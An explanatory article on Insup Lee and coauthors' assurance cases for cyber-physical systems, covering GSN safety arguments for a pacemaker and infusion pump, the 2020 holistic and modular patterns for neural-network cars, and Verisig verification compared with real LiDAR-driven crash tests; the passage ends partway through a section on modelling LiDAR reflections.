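# Insup Lee and coauthors on assurance cases for cyber-physical systems with neural networks

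## What is an assurance case, and why do neural networks make one hard to build?

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system will behave as claimed in a defined environment. Manufacturers use assurance cases to persuade someone outside the project, usually a regulator, that a product is fit for use. When the claims are about safety, engineers call the document a safety case. Safety cases are common in European aviation, rail and nuclear power, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more recently requested them from makers of some medical devices.

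Insup Lee is a professor of computer and information science at the University of Pennsylvania, where he co-founded and directs the PRECISE Center. Since about 2010, he and his coauthors have built assurance cases for a pacemaker, an infusion pump and a small ground vehicle. *Assurance Case Patterns for Cyber-Physical Systems with Deep Neural Networks* (Kaur, Ivanov and colleagues, 2020), on which Lee is the last author, extended the approach to cars that contain neural networks. The work was partly funded by Assured Autonomy, a research programme that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced in August 2017. According to DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* description, the programme aims for "continual assurance" of systems that learn, which means that engineers give a provisional assurance at design time and keep checking it once the system is running.

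All of these machines are cyber-physical systems, meaning that software controls them through sensors and actuators (parts that act on the world, such as motors, brakes and pumps). They work in a closed loop. Sensors send readings to a controller, the controller moves the machine, and the movement changes the next readings. Lee, Ayoub and colleagues (2016), in *Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe hospital treatment in the same terms, with monitors as the sensors, infusion pumps and ventilators as the actuators, and the patient as the thing being controlled. The loop matters for safety because an error that looks harmless in one step can grow over the following ones.

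### Claims, strategies and evidence

Lee's group draws its assurance cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language from the University of York. A GSN diagram breaks one broad claim at the top into narrower claims, until evidence can support each one directly. Kaur and colleagues chose GSN over the rival Claims, Arguments and Evidence notation because GSN makes the reasoning between a claim and its sub-claims explicit.

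A fragment of the pacemaker assurance case in *Assurance Cases in Model-Driven Development of the Pacemaker Software* (Jee, Lee and Sokolsky, 2010) shows how the main symbols are used. A pacemaker delivers an electrical pulse when the heart fails to beat in time. The longest wait it normally allows between two beats is the "lower rate interval".

| Element | Symbol | Example from the pacemaker case |
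|---|---|---|
| Claim | Rectangle | The model of the software satisfies all the desired properties |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue over the desired properties one at a time |
| Narrower claim | Rectangle | The model never exceeds the lower rate interval |
| Evidence | Circle | The model checker's result for that property |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | The requirements come from Boston Scientific's specification |
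| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | The hardware is reliable |

A rectangle with a diamond beneath it marks an undeveloped claim, one that the argument needs but nobody has yet supported.

The evidence in this fragment comes from verification, a proof that a model satisfies a property for every case within stated assumptions. Jee and colleagues modelled the pacemaker's behaviour as a timed automaton, a diagram of states and transitions with clocks attached. They then ran UPPAAL, a program that checks every state such a model can reach. One property was that the clock x never exceeds the lower rate interval unless the pacemaker is in a special mode that gives the heart extra time to recover its own rhythm. The model passed this check and three others.

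### Why evidence about the product?

Regulators have traditionally looked closely at how a company works. They ask whether it follows standards for quality and risk management, and the company answers with checklists and supporting documents. Lee's group objected in *Assurance Cases for Model-based Development of Medical Devices* (Ayoub, Kim and colleagues, 2012) that checklists are expensive and may discourage companies from trying better development methods. The group wrote that "Good process is necessary but not sufficient," and its main objection was that checklists do not evaluate the product.

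The pacemaker case is an early attempt at the alternative. Its main argument makes three claims, in the order in which the team built the software. The first is that the model satisfies the desired properties, and the team used UPPAAL to support this claim. The second is that the code generator correctly turns the model into code. This claim relies on a published correctness argument for the generator, plus a review and testing of the parts that the team had to change by hand for its 8-bit chip. The third is that the resulting code satisfies the same properties within an acceptable timing tolerance. To support it, the team tested the code in a simulator, measured its delays, adjusted the timing conditions to allow for them, and checked the revised model again.

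This layout makes it fairly easy to see what a reviewer would gain by asking for more evidence. Testing cannot cover every possible delay, so a reviewer might demand a worst-case analysis of execution time instead. Jee and colleagues point out that this change would affect only one claim in the argument. The layout also shows that the case contains no hazard analysis and depends on the designer having extracted every important safety property from the specification. A complete case for a real pacemaker would have to address both points.

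The FDA became involved in this work through infusion pumps. Patient-controlled pumps deliver painkillers, usually opioids, when the patient presses a button, and an overdose can stop the patient's breathing. According to Lee and colleagues, from 2005 through 2009 the FDA received more than 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps, and there were 87 recalls. In 2010 the agency issued draft guidance calling on pump makers to submit a safety case before marketing a device, so that the agency could judge whether the case was convincing.

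FDA researchers and the Pennsylvania group worked together on a public example for manufacturers to follow, including a set of safety requirements, a reference model and a safety case. Kim, Ayoub and colleagues, including FDA staff, describe building the software in *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software* (2011). The team could express only 20 of the 97 safety requirements precisely enough to verify them on the model. Some of the others concerned details that the model omitted, such as how the motor finishes a stroke. Others were too vague to check, such as the requirement that flow discontinuity at low flows "should be minimal", which defined neither "low" nor "minimal".

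In *A Safety Case Pattern for Model-Based Development Approach* (2012), Ayoub, Kim and colleagues turned the pump argument into a pattern, a reusable template that developers fill in for a particular system. They called it "from_to" because it argues from a model to an implementation. The top claim is that the implementation satisfies some property. One line of support combines the claims that the model is correct and that the implementation is consistent with it. A second line comes from testing the implementation directly, which is needed because proof on the model covered only about a fifth of the pump's requirements.

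A pattern gives the manufacturer a structure to start from and the reviewer a familiar one to follow, but it does not guarantee a good argument. In the pump project, the team translated the reference model by hand from one modelling language into another, and Lee and colleagues concede that they had no explicit evidence that the two versions meant the same thing. If the translation were wrong, they would have verified the wrong model. They suggest exhaustively testing one version against the other as a possible remedy.

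### The model is safe, and the model is valid

Weimer, Sokolsky and colleagues (2014) start from that worry in *Towards Assurance Cases for Resilient Control Systems*. Their example is the LandShark, an electric unmanned vehicle with a cruise control that has to keep working while an attacker falsifies sensor data. From three sources of speed readings, its estimator computes a speed that fits the readings while treating as few sensors as possible as compromised. This works only if the attacker controls fewer than half of the sensors, which here means at most one. The assurance case is an argument that the error in the estimated speed stays within a known bound.

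A published proof establishes this for a mathematical model of the vehicle. At each step, Weimer and colleagues ask for a "technique sub-claim", that the analysis was sound, and a "model sub-claim", that the model it used was accurate. The model sub-claim usually leads to another model, closer to the hardware, which needs the same two sub-claims. The estimator's discrete-time model, for example, derives from a simplified continuous model, which derives from a fuller one based on the physics of the motors and wheels.

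The chain has to stop somewhere, and it stops at measurements. The equation for each motor is

J · dω/dt = αi − Bω − (r/g)F + ε

where ω is the motor's angular velocity, i the current, F the force at the wheels, B the rotational resistance and ε the model's error. The constants J, α, r and g (the moment of inertia, the torque per unit of current, the tire radius and the gear ratio) come from data sheets. B and ε do not. The procedure for finding them is to lift the vehicle off its wheels, so that F is zero, run the motor over its whole range of currents, and wait each time for a steady speed. The equation then reduces to ω = (α/B)i + ε/B, a straight line. Its slope gives B, and the largest departure from the line gives a bound on ε.

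Kaur and colleagues condense this chain into an argument with two branches, one for the claim that the model has the safety property and one for the claim that the model matches the real system closely enough (the model-validity claim). Together, these claims support the conclusion that the real system is safe.

The argument needs both branches. Even a flawless proof may establish nothing about the real vehicle if its model underestimates the motor's resistance, and even if a model fits every measurement, someone still has to show that the behaviour it describes is safe. "Closely enough" has a fairly definite meaning in the LandShark case, because the proof allows for any error up to a stated bound. The measurements only have to show that the real errors stay within that bound.

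Even then, the conclusion holds only under the stated operating conditions: a dry, almost level surface and a vehicle driving nearly straight. One step in the argument is also weaker than the diagram suggests, because it requires a formal comparison between the simplified and full models that the team did not carry out. According to a footnote, they used a standard simplification method instead.

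### How much confidence does an argument deserve?

Gaps like this one make it unclear how far a reviewer should trust a safety argument that appears complete. Lee's group adopted other researchers' proposal to separate the safety argument from a confidence argument. The safety argument gives reasons to think the device is safe, for example that it passed its tests. The confidence argument gives reasons to trust that evidence, for example that the tests were thorough. Ayoub, Kim and colleagues proposed a method for constructing confidence arguments and finding the weaknesses they have to address in *A Systematic Approach to Justifying Sufficient Confidence in Software Safety Arguments* (2012).

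A year later the group tried putting numbers on the reviewer's judgment. In *Assessing the Overall Sufficiency of Safety Arguments*, Ayoub, Chang and colleagues (2013) address confirmation bias, the tendency to notice whatever supports an existing belief. They cite the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. The people who wrote and reviewed that safety case assumed the aircraft was safe because of its past record, and missed the design flaws that later destroyed one. They propose making reviewers rate each piece of evidence twice, once for how sufficient it is and once for how insufficient. If a reviewer gives 0.5 for sufficiency and 0.2 for insufficiency, the remaining 0.3 is uncertainty.

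A formula then combines the ratings up to the top claim. Suppose two independent pieces of evidence support the same claim and both receive the ratings above. Dempster's rule, one of the paper's two formulas, multiplies the ratings together, discards contradictory combinations (0.2 of the total) and rescales the rest. Belief that the support is sufficient rises to (0.25 + 0.15 + 0.15) / 0.8, or about 0.69. Belief that it is insufficient stays at 0.2, and uncertainty falls to about 0.11. The rise depends on the two pieces being independent, which two test reports from the same laboratory might not be. *Representation of Confidence in Assurance Cases* (2016), a later paper by Lian Duan with Lee and others, used a probability curve, the beta distribution, to show both the degree of confidence in a claim and the uncertainty around it.

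It is unclear whether such calculations help. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any of the techniques would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually offered an example with a plausible-looking answer, but no controlled experiment or study of past cases. That objection also applies to the worked examples of 2013.

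These numbers also differ from the output of a confidence monitor, a program that estimates, during operation, the probability that an assumption holds. A reviewer's 0.69 is a judgment about an argument, and there is no obvious series of events to check it against. Engineers can check a monitor's estimates, which concern the machine's present situation, by comparing many of them with what actually happened.

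### What a neural network changes

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, which a training procedure sets using example data. DARPA's briefing for prospective participants in Assured Autonomy used car brakes to illustrate the difficulty. Engineers can assure the safety of an electronic brake that a driver operates, but they could not do so for an automatic brake that relies on a camera, a trained neural network and a controller that learns.

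The first difficulty is that nobody can read a network's behaviour from its design. In the pacemaker, a reviewer can find the timing condition that enforces the lower rate interval and trace it from the specification through the model to the code. A trained network has no equivalent condition to trace. Its developers know its structure and all of its parameter values, but Kaur and colleagues note that it is still hard to interpret what it will do with a slightly altered or unfamiliar input. The analytical methods behind the earlier cases are therefore difficult to apply.

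The second difficulty is knowing what to require of the network. Some of the infusion pump's requirements were too vague to formalise, but its engineers could at least ask for a definition of "low flow". For a network that recognises cars in camera images, a full specification would have to separate every possible image that contains a car from every one that does not. Kaur and colleagues point out that there is no way to produce a provably exhaustive list of requirements for such components. Meeting every requirement on an incomplete list would not show that the car is safe. This limits earlier argument patterns for machine learning, which mostly concerned the component's own function or performance.

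Engineers can often state a precise requirement for the whole machine, such as that the car never hits a wall. Kaur and colleagues therefore made their top claim about the closed-loop system and looked for software tools that could support it. Some tools perform verification, and others perform falsification, a systematic search for a case that violates a property. A search that finds no violation is evidence of safety but not proof, because it may have missed one. For networks that take camera images, falsification was the main option in 2020, since the number of possible images made verifying the whole system infeasible. Kaur and colleagues also found that some tools analyse the network by itself and others analyse the complete loop, and they wrote one argument pattern for each kind.

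## How do the two patterns of 2020 argue that a system is safe?

Both patterns lead to a top claim about the whole machine, but engineers treat the neural network differently in each. In the holistic pattern, they analyse the network together with the rest of the machine. In the modular pattern, they assume that the network has some useful property, argue that the machine is safe if the network has that property, and support the assumption separately.

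### Why argue about the whole loop?

Kaur and colleagues cite an earlier pattern for learned components, published in 2017 by Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann for automated driving. It is an argument for accepting the risk that remains because of the component's shortcomings. Picardi, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York set out a more detailed alternative in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*. Its top claim is that a trained model satisfies its safety requirements in a defined operating environment. Separate confidence arguments cover the requirements, the data, the model and the test results. For example, if a system has previously failed to recognise pedestrians pushing bicycles, engineers require enough of these pedestrians in the training data, and then check that the data includes them.

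Kaur and colleagues object that component patterns provide no assurance about the specifications of the entire system. This is only partly fair to the York group, because Picardi and colleagues describe their argument as one part of a larger one, with further claims about integrating, monitoring and updating the component. They also derive the component's requirements from a safety analysis of the whole system, but leave that analysis outside the scope of their paper. A reviewer would still have to ask why meeting these requirements makes the car safe, and analysing the closed loop is one way to answer.

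A network's accuracy is not enough to tell whether the system is safe, as simulations in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) show. In one simulation, a network triggered the brakes when it detected a cow on the road. It classified 95% of its validation images correctly, but most runs with images that it misclassified ended in a collision. In another, a network failed to recognise a car less than 5 metres ahead, but the error made no difference because the braking system relied on radar at such short range.

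### The holistic pattern: a car in a hallway

For either pattern, engineers first build a mathematical model of everything except the network, including the vehicle, its sensors and its surroundings. The network is already a mathematical function, so they can connect it directly to this model. The model-validity claim therefore concerns only the parts outside the network.

The example for the holistic pattern is an F1/10, a one-tenth-scale autonomous racing car. It drives through an empty hallway at constant throttle and no more than 5 metres per second. A small neural network sets the steering based on readings from a LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams.

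Kaur and colleagues' top claim is that the car's distance from the walls is greater than zero at every time step of the drive, for every starting position in a chosen set. The claim does not cover other starting positions or, as worded, the moments between time steps.

The argument then splits into the usual two branches. The evidence for the claim that the model is safe is a result from Verisig, a verification tool that Ivanov, Lee and others built for machines with neural network controllers. The main attraction of the holistic pattern is that nobody has to specify the correct steering command for each position, because Verisig checks only whether the car reaches a wall.

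The model-validity claim has two sub-claims, one about how the car moves and one about what the LiDAR measures. The model of the car's movement is the "kinematic bicycle model", which treats each pair of wheels as a single wheel. Its equation for turning is

dθ/dt = (v cos β / (l_f + l_r)) · tan δ

where θ is the car's heading, v its speed, δ the steering angle, β the angle between the heading and the actual direction of travel, and l_f and l_r the distances from the car's centre to its front and rear. Kaur and colleagues support the sub-claim by pointing out that the model is known to work well for front-steering cars at low speeds, and that this is such a car. That is a reason to expect a good fit, but it does not tell a reviewer how large the errors are on this particular vehicle.

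The LiDAR model calculates 1,081 distances, one for each beam in a scan. If a wall is at distance d and a beam meets it at an angle a from the perpendicular, the reading is d / cos a. For a wall 1.5 metres away and a beam 60 degrees from the perpendicular, the reading should be 3 metres. Near a turn, the beams can reach up to four walls, so the model divides the hallway into three regions with different equations.

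These equations describe an ideal sensor with no noise, in a hallway whose shape is known exactly. This idealization is the weakest point in the case. Unlike the LandShark case, this one gives no bound on the sensor's errors, so it is unclear what measurement would show that the model is accurate enough. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that models of sensing are hard to validate and list this problem among their main directions for future work. It is a practical problem, since the real car crashed in some of the group's experiments.

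### The modular pattern: automatic emergency braking

The camera in the second case produces colour images of 1000 by 600 pixels, and Dreossi and colleagues calculate that there are 256 to the power of 1.8 million possible images of that size. The modular pattern keeps them out of the system-level analysis by removing the network from it. It uses an assume/guarantee argument, which has the following form:

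1. If a network has property φ, the model of the machine combined with that network is safe.
2. This network has property φ.
3. Therefore, the model combined with this network is safe.

To support the first premise, engineers replace the network with an abstraction, a simplified stand-in, and assume only φ about it. This leaves a conventional system that older tools can analyse. To support the second premise, they use tools that examine the network by itself.

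The method is most convincing when φ is simple. Kaur and colleagues give the example of a network that controls a machine with linear dynamics and bounded disturbances. Here φ is the property that the network's output stays within certain limits whenever its input does. Both premises would rest on proof, because a published theorem gives the set of states that the machine can reach when φ holds, and existing tools can verify the limits on the network's output.

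The worked example, taken from Dreossi and colleagues, is less favourable. They simulated a car approaching a stationary car on a desert highway. The moving car's automatic emergency braking system uses radar to detect obstacles up to 30 metres away. Beyond that range, it relies entirely on a camera and a neural network that decides whether the image contains a car. Kaur and colleagues make the following claims about this system.

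| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| If the car starts farther away than its braking distance, it never hits the stationary car | The next two claims together |
| The model combined with the network has this property | The four claims in the last four rows |
| The model matches the real system closely enough | None: undeveloped |
| The model is safe if the network never misclassifies the stationary car | A search for collisions with a falsification tool, Breach |
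| The network correctly classifies every image that a simplified version of it gets wrong | Test results |
| The sampling used to find those images was sufficient | Measures of coverage could provide evidence |
| The network makes no errors on any other images | None: undeveloped |

Property φ is therefore "no misclassifications of the stationary car". The last three claims in the table are meant to establish φ without testing every image, and they depend on the simplified version of the network.

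Dreossi and colleagues built their simplified versions by restricting the images to one scene. They started with a picture of a desert road and varied the other car's position across the road, its distance from the camera, and the brightness. Each possible image then corresponds to a point in a cube. They chose 1,000 points with a method that spreads them more evenly than random sampling, so that large gaps are less likely. They generated the image for each point and recorded whether the network detected the car. They then interpolated between the results to predict the network's answer at every other point.

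Kaur and colleagues reduce the cube to a square by assuming that only the stationary car's position can vary. In their argument, engineers find all the positions at which the simplified version fails to detect the car, generate the corresponding images, and test the real network on them. If the network detects the car in all of these images and makes no errors anywhere else, it makes no errors at all.

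The reasoning is sound, but it depends mostly on the claim that there are no errors anywhere else. That claim requires a "safe" approximation, one that may raise false alarms but never misses an image that the real network would get wrong. Kaur and colleagues mark this claim as undeveloped and propose that researchers develop techniques to support it.

The published results suggest how difficult that would be. Dreossi and colleagues compared their approximations with two well-known image networks on 300 randomly chosen test cases. The approximation disagreed with the network in about 9% of cases for AlexNet and about 17% for Inception-v3. Some of these disagreements may have been harmless false alarms, but the figures don't show that all of them were. The researchers also found a point where Inception-v3 missed the car, although it detected the car at all the sampled points nearby. If the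 sampling had skipped that point, interpolation between its neighbours would probably have predicted a correct answer.

The two descriptions of the brakes also differ. According to Kaur and colleagues, the system brakes fully as soon as it detects an obstacle. In the original simulation, if the system detects an obstacle more than 30 metres away, it enters a warning mode in which the driver is supposed to brake, and it brakes automatically if the driver does not. A car that first warns its driver needs more room to stop. Anyone developing the model-validity claim would have to determine which description is right for the car in question.

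### Is the inference valid?

The assume/guarantee inference is logically valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if both premises are. If engineers prove both premises, they have proved that the model is safe, and only the model-validity claim remains.

In the braking case, however, the evidence for both premises comes from searches. Breach searches for a collision in a system with a perfect network, and the tests search for an image that the real network misclassifies. Either search could miss a counterexample, and the argument's deductive form does not reduce that risk. Dreossi and colleagues acknowledge that for systems of this kind "one cannot expect to prove system correctness".

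They also say that engineers would need two things to turn the method into verification. One is a tool that can prove safety for the simplified systems, and the other is a systematic way to cover every remaining case in which the network's output matters, but neither existed for this car.

If the tests find a single misclassified image, φ is false and the argument no longer supports its conclusion. The car may still be safe, because the premise only covers what happens if φ is true. AlexNet and Inception-v3 both misclassified some of the images in the experiments, so an engineer who tried to complete the case with either network under the same conditions, using "no misclassifications" as the property, would have to abandon the case or choose another property.

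### A property stronger than the car needs

A weaker property would do, as a short calculation shows. Suppose the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, with no delay. (These figures are for illustration and come from neither paper.) A car travelling at speed v then needs v²/16 metres to stop:

- At 20 m/s (72 km/h), it stops in 25 metres. The radar detects the obstacle at 30 metres, so the car stops in time even if the network never recognises anything.
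- At 25 m/s (90 km/h), it needs about 39 metres. The radar would detect the obstacle too late, so the network has to detect it by the time it is 39 metres away, and the brakes have to stay on until the radar takes over.

The network begins to matter at about 22 m/s, where the braking distance equals the radar's range. Below that speed, no misclassification can cause a collision. Above it, the network can still fail to recognise a car at 60 metres without causing harm, as long as it recognises the car in time. Requiring "no misclassifications" rules out all of these harmless errors.

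Dreossi and colleagues designed their method to make this distinction. They first simulate the car with a perfect network and then with one that is always wrong. Some combinations of speed and distance are safe in the first simulation but unsafe in the second. These make up the "region of uncertainty", the only region where the network's answers can determine whether there is a collision. They search for misclassified images within that region and test each one in the full simulation to see whether the car crashes.

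With AlexNet, a misclassification led to a collision when the car started at 25 mph and 40 metres from the obstacle, but not when it started at the same speed from 45 metres. These speeds are much lower than in the calculation above (25 mph is about 11 m/s), so the simulated system must have braked later or more gently than the calculation assumes. The speed at which the network starts to affect safety depends on the vehicle, which is another reason to derive the network's requirement from an analysis of the whole loop.

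The modular case omits this last step. Kaur and colleagues classify the method as a tool for analysing whole systems, but in the braking case they use only the part that finds misclassifications, as evidence about the network. They could have kept the modular structure and chosen a better φ, such as "the network detects a stationary car before the braking distance for the current speed is reached". This property would be harder to state precisely and to test, because it involves the car's speed as well as the image, but it would be more likely to be true.

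Researchers seldom write down requirements of this kind. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a study of the assumptions behind guarantees for cyber-physical systems, found that explicit assumptions about neural networks were rare, even behind guarantees of safety and performance, where networks are common in practice. Many of the analyses also seemed to assume accurate sensing without saying so. In a modular argument, the writer would at least have to state that assumption, and a reviewer could then challenge it.

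### What the cases were for

Kaur and colleagues anticipate the objection that neither case shows its car to be safe. They call the cases "no more than illustrations" and say they did not try to elaborate the arguments fully or look for every weakness. They wanted to see whether existing tools could supply the evidence each pattern requires, and to turn the gaps into requirements for new tools. Besides safe approximations and better validation of sensor models, they ask for system-level verification that can handle larger problems and for formal requirements for networks that interpret images. They also propose adding arguments about monitoring during operation.

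This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the cases are incomplete. A reviewer learns more from a diagram with a diamond under an unsupported claim than from a paragraph that doesn't mention the gap. But the diamonds mark only missing evidence. The braking diagram doesn't show that "no misclassifications" is a poor choice of property, or that an experiment had already contradicted it. A reviewer would have to compare the argument with the source of its evidence to notice either problem.

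### Have other researchers used the patterns?

There is evidence that other researchers know about the patterns, but little evidence that they have used them. *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns* (Odu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes the 2020 paper among 92 studies published between 2003 and 2023, but does not discuss it or include it in its list of the 16 most cited. That list includes two of the Pennsylvania group's 2012 papers and an earlier York paper on a pattern for machine learning in medical diagnosis. The York paper had 41 citations in December 2023, and the last paper on the list had 32.

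Sung Une Lee, Zhu and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, included the 2020 paper among the 112 primary studies in a more recent review, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026). They describe it in half a sentence, as extending earlier patterns to deep learning "with robustness testing and neural-network evaluation", and leave out the closed-loop argument, which was the paper's main contribution. They gave the paper an average quality score of about 3.5 out of 5, close to the average for all 112 studies. The score is hard to interpret because the same eleven marks recur for every fifth study in that part of their table.

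Their main criticism is that a whole group of patterns, including this one, does not address the risks of the most advanced AI systems, such as abilities that developers discover only after training, frequent updates, and tasks with no agreed correct answer. That is accurate, although Kaur and colleagues were writing about cars with a fixed network and a physical safety property. Whether the car hits the wall has a clear correct answer, and much of their approach depends on having one.

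Component patterns have a clearer record of use. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) builds on a safety case for the object-detection component of an automated valet parking system. That safety case takes its structure from established patterns for machine learning components, including those of AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), a framework that combines argument patterns with a development process. A manufacturer that buys or trains a detector separately may find this kind of argument easier to adopt, because the team responsible for the detector can write it without a verified model of the whole car.

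## What does formal verification show about a real car?

In the assurance case for the hallway car, the evidence that the model is safe comes from Verisig, a reachability analysis tool. Verisig computes a set containing every state the car could reach from a given range of starting states. If no state in the set is a collision, the modelled car cannot crash.

### How Verisig works

Differential equations describe how a car's position, speed and heading change over time. A neural network is a chain of functions that doesn't involve time, so older reachability analysis tools could not analyze a car and its network together. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) solved this by rewriting the network as differential equations too.

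Their method requires a network with smooth activation functions. Each neuron calculates a weighted sum of its inputs, x, and passes it through an activation function such as the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The slope of the sigmoid depends only on its own value:

dσ/dx = σ(x) · (1 − σ(x))

Ivanov and colleagues introduce an artificial time t and define g(t, x) = σ(tx). The chain rule then gives

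∂g/∂t = x · g · (1 − g), with g(0, x) = 0.5

At t = 1, g equals σ(x), the neuron's output. For x = 2, g starts at 0.5, rises at an initial rate of 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and reaches about 0.88 at t = 1. This step involves no approximation. A similar equation works for the hyperbolic tangent, the activation function in the racing car's networks.

Verisig treats each layer of the network as one mode of a hybrid system, a model whose variables change continuously within a mode and can jump when the mode changes. In each mode, a variable t rises from 0 to 1. When t reaches 1, the system moves to the next layer, calculates the new weighted sums and resets t to 0. The last layer produces the steering command, which goes into the car's equations. The car moves for a tenth of a second, the LiDAR model produces new readings, and the cycle repeats.

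Verisig passes this combined system to Flow\*, an existing reachability tool. No general method can calculate the reachable states of such systems exactly, so Flow\* computes an over-approximation, a larger set certain to contain them all. It represents the set with Taylor models, each a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. If the larger set stays clear of the walls, so does the modelled car. If it touches a wall, the result is inconclusive, because the car may never reach that part of the set.

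Errors accumulate from step to step, so users divide the starting range into slices and verify each one separately. An early test was Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to roll backwards up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. Ivanov and colleagues proved that their network would score at least 90 from every slice except the last. They then found a starting point in that slice from which it scored 88, so in this case the failed proof pointed to a real fault.

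### The racing car in a model hallway

Mountain Car's network has only two inputs, position and speed. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, chose the F1/10 racing car as a harder test because its network steers from LiDAR readings. The modelled car starts anywhere in a 20 cm range in the middle of the hallway and drives for 7 seconds, long enough to take one right turn. They aimed to verify that the car never comes within 30 cm of either wall.

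The team trained the networks in simulation with two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and its more stable successor, TD3. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons. Most of the controllers, twelve in all, used only 21 of the LiDAR's 1,081 rays, and Verisig verified seven of those twelve. The team stopped the verification runs for four others, which were still unfinished after ten hours on the smallest slices, and the software crashed on the last one.

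The largest case that Verisig could handle was a controller with 41 rays. Two of the 100 slices were still running after 24 hours, so the proof does not cover 4 millimetres of the starting range. Verisig did not finish on either of the 61-ray controllers.

The network accounted for only about a tenth of the verification time. Most of the difficulty came from the model of the car, especially of its LiDAR. If a wall is 0.75 metres away, a ray that meets it at 80 degrees from the perpendicular gives a reading of 4.3 metres, and a ray at 81 degrees gives 4.8 metres. One degree of uncertainty about the car's heading therefore becomes almost half a metre of uncertainty in the reading. Near a corner, this uncertainty may also leave open which of two walls a ray will hit, so Verisig has to analyse both cases separately.

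How smoothly a network steered affected verification time more than its size did. Two of the TD3 networks with 128 neurons per layer took less time to verify on average than the three with 64. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a large, smooth network may be easier to verify than a small one that reacts sharply to slight changes in its input.

### The racing car in a real hallway

The team then tested the twelve 21-ray controllers on a real car in a hallway with the same dimensions as the model. Each controller made ten 7-second runs with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten with the hallway unmodified. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall, a weaker requirement than the 0.3-metre margin in the proof.

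| Controllers | Verification result | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five trained with TD3 | Verified in 0.5 cm slices | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| One trained with TD3 | Software crashed | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Two trained with DDPG | Verified, but only in 0.2 cm slices | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Four trained with DDPG | Not finished | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
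| All twelve | | 109 of 120 | 76 of 120 |

With the surfaces covered, about 91% of the runs were safe. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification is "strongly correlated with safe performance" when the LiDAR model is accurate. The counts support this only weakly, because the verified controllers were safe in 64 of 70 runs and the unverified ones in 45 of 50, which is nearly the same rate. The runs suggest that the model was approximately right under these conditions, but they don't show that verified controllers were safer than unverified ones.

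The car crashed 44 times in the unmodified hallway, compared with 11 in the modified one. A LiDAR ray that hits a reflective surface may not return to the sensor, which then reports open space where there is a wall. The two verified DDPG controllers crashed in 18 of their 20 runs, even though each had a proof that it would stay 0.3 metres from the walls. The proofs were still correct, but they applied only to a car whose LiDAR never fails.

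Verisig could verify these two controllers only after the team had cut the starting range into smaller slices. Ivanov and colleagues interpret this as a sign that a network may be sensitive to disturbances in its input. But the sign was not reliable, since two of the controllers that Verisig could not verify at all were safe in 8 of 10 runs.

The team reproduced the failures in simulation by removing five rays near the turn. One of the two verified DDPG controllers was then safe in 24% of the simulated runs, while a verified TD3 controller was safe in 83%. The team tried but failed to train a controller that could handle missing rays.

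### What the proof supports in the assurance case

The top claim that Kaur and colleagues make about the hallway car is broader than the property that Verisig checked.

| | Top claim | Verified property |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The real car | A model of the car |
| Starting positions | A set that the case does not specify | A 20 cm range |
| Duration | The car's whole trajectory, of unstated length | 7 seconds |
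| Speed | Up to 5 m/s | Up to about 2.4 m/s |
| Distance from the walls | More than zero | At least 0.3 metres |
| LiDAR | A model with 1,081 rays | 21 rays, or 41 for one controller |

Stating the starting range, the time limit and the number of rays in the claim would remove most of these differences, and the proof would then match the claim about the model. The equations also differ slightly. The case includes the slip angle β, but Ivanov and colleagues set it to zero because most reachability tools cannot handle the function that defines it. They did not observe significant differences in the model's predictions as a result.

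In hallways with reflective surfaces, the experiments contradict the sub-claim that the LiDAR model is accurate. Restricting the claim to hallways without them would not save it, because LiDAR faults caused crashes even after the team had covered most of the reflective surfaces. The team would need either a better model of the LiDAR or a way to detect missing rays while the car is driving.

The time limit is a separate problem. The car reaches top speed before the first turn and is roughly in the middle of the next hallway when the 7 seconds end. The proof does not show that a second turn would be safe, because it assumes that the car starts below top speed and within the 20 cm range. At the end of the run the car is at top speed, and the verified property guarantees only that it is at least 0.3 metres from the walls. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025)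 describes a method with no time limit. In its simplest example, a car is at distance p from an obstacle, and its controller chooses a velocity v (negative when the car is approaching) at least every T seconds. The controller may choose any velocity for which p + Tv is greater than zero. The car then cannot reach the obstacle before the next decision, when the same reasoning applies again, so it is safe for as long as it drives. Engineers still have to prove that a particular network's outputs always satisfy the rule. The rule also depends on the car's true distance from the obstacle, which a faulty LiDAR would not provide.

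### Adding reflections to the model

Ivanov, Lee and others released Verisig 2.0 in 2021. It uses Taylor model preconditioning, which changes the coordinates used to describe the reachable set so that the error intervals grow more slowly. This makes the calculation more accurate, but it does not correct a LiDAR model that leaves out reflections.

In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Waite, Robey and colleagues, including Ivanov but not Lee, changed the model instead. They kept the equations for an ideal LiDAR and trained a network on 115 of the real runs from 2019 to predict which of the 21 rays would fail at each position and heading. The model sets the readings for those rays to the LiDAR's maximum range, as if nothing were there.

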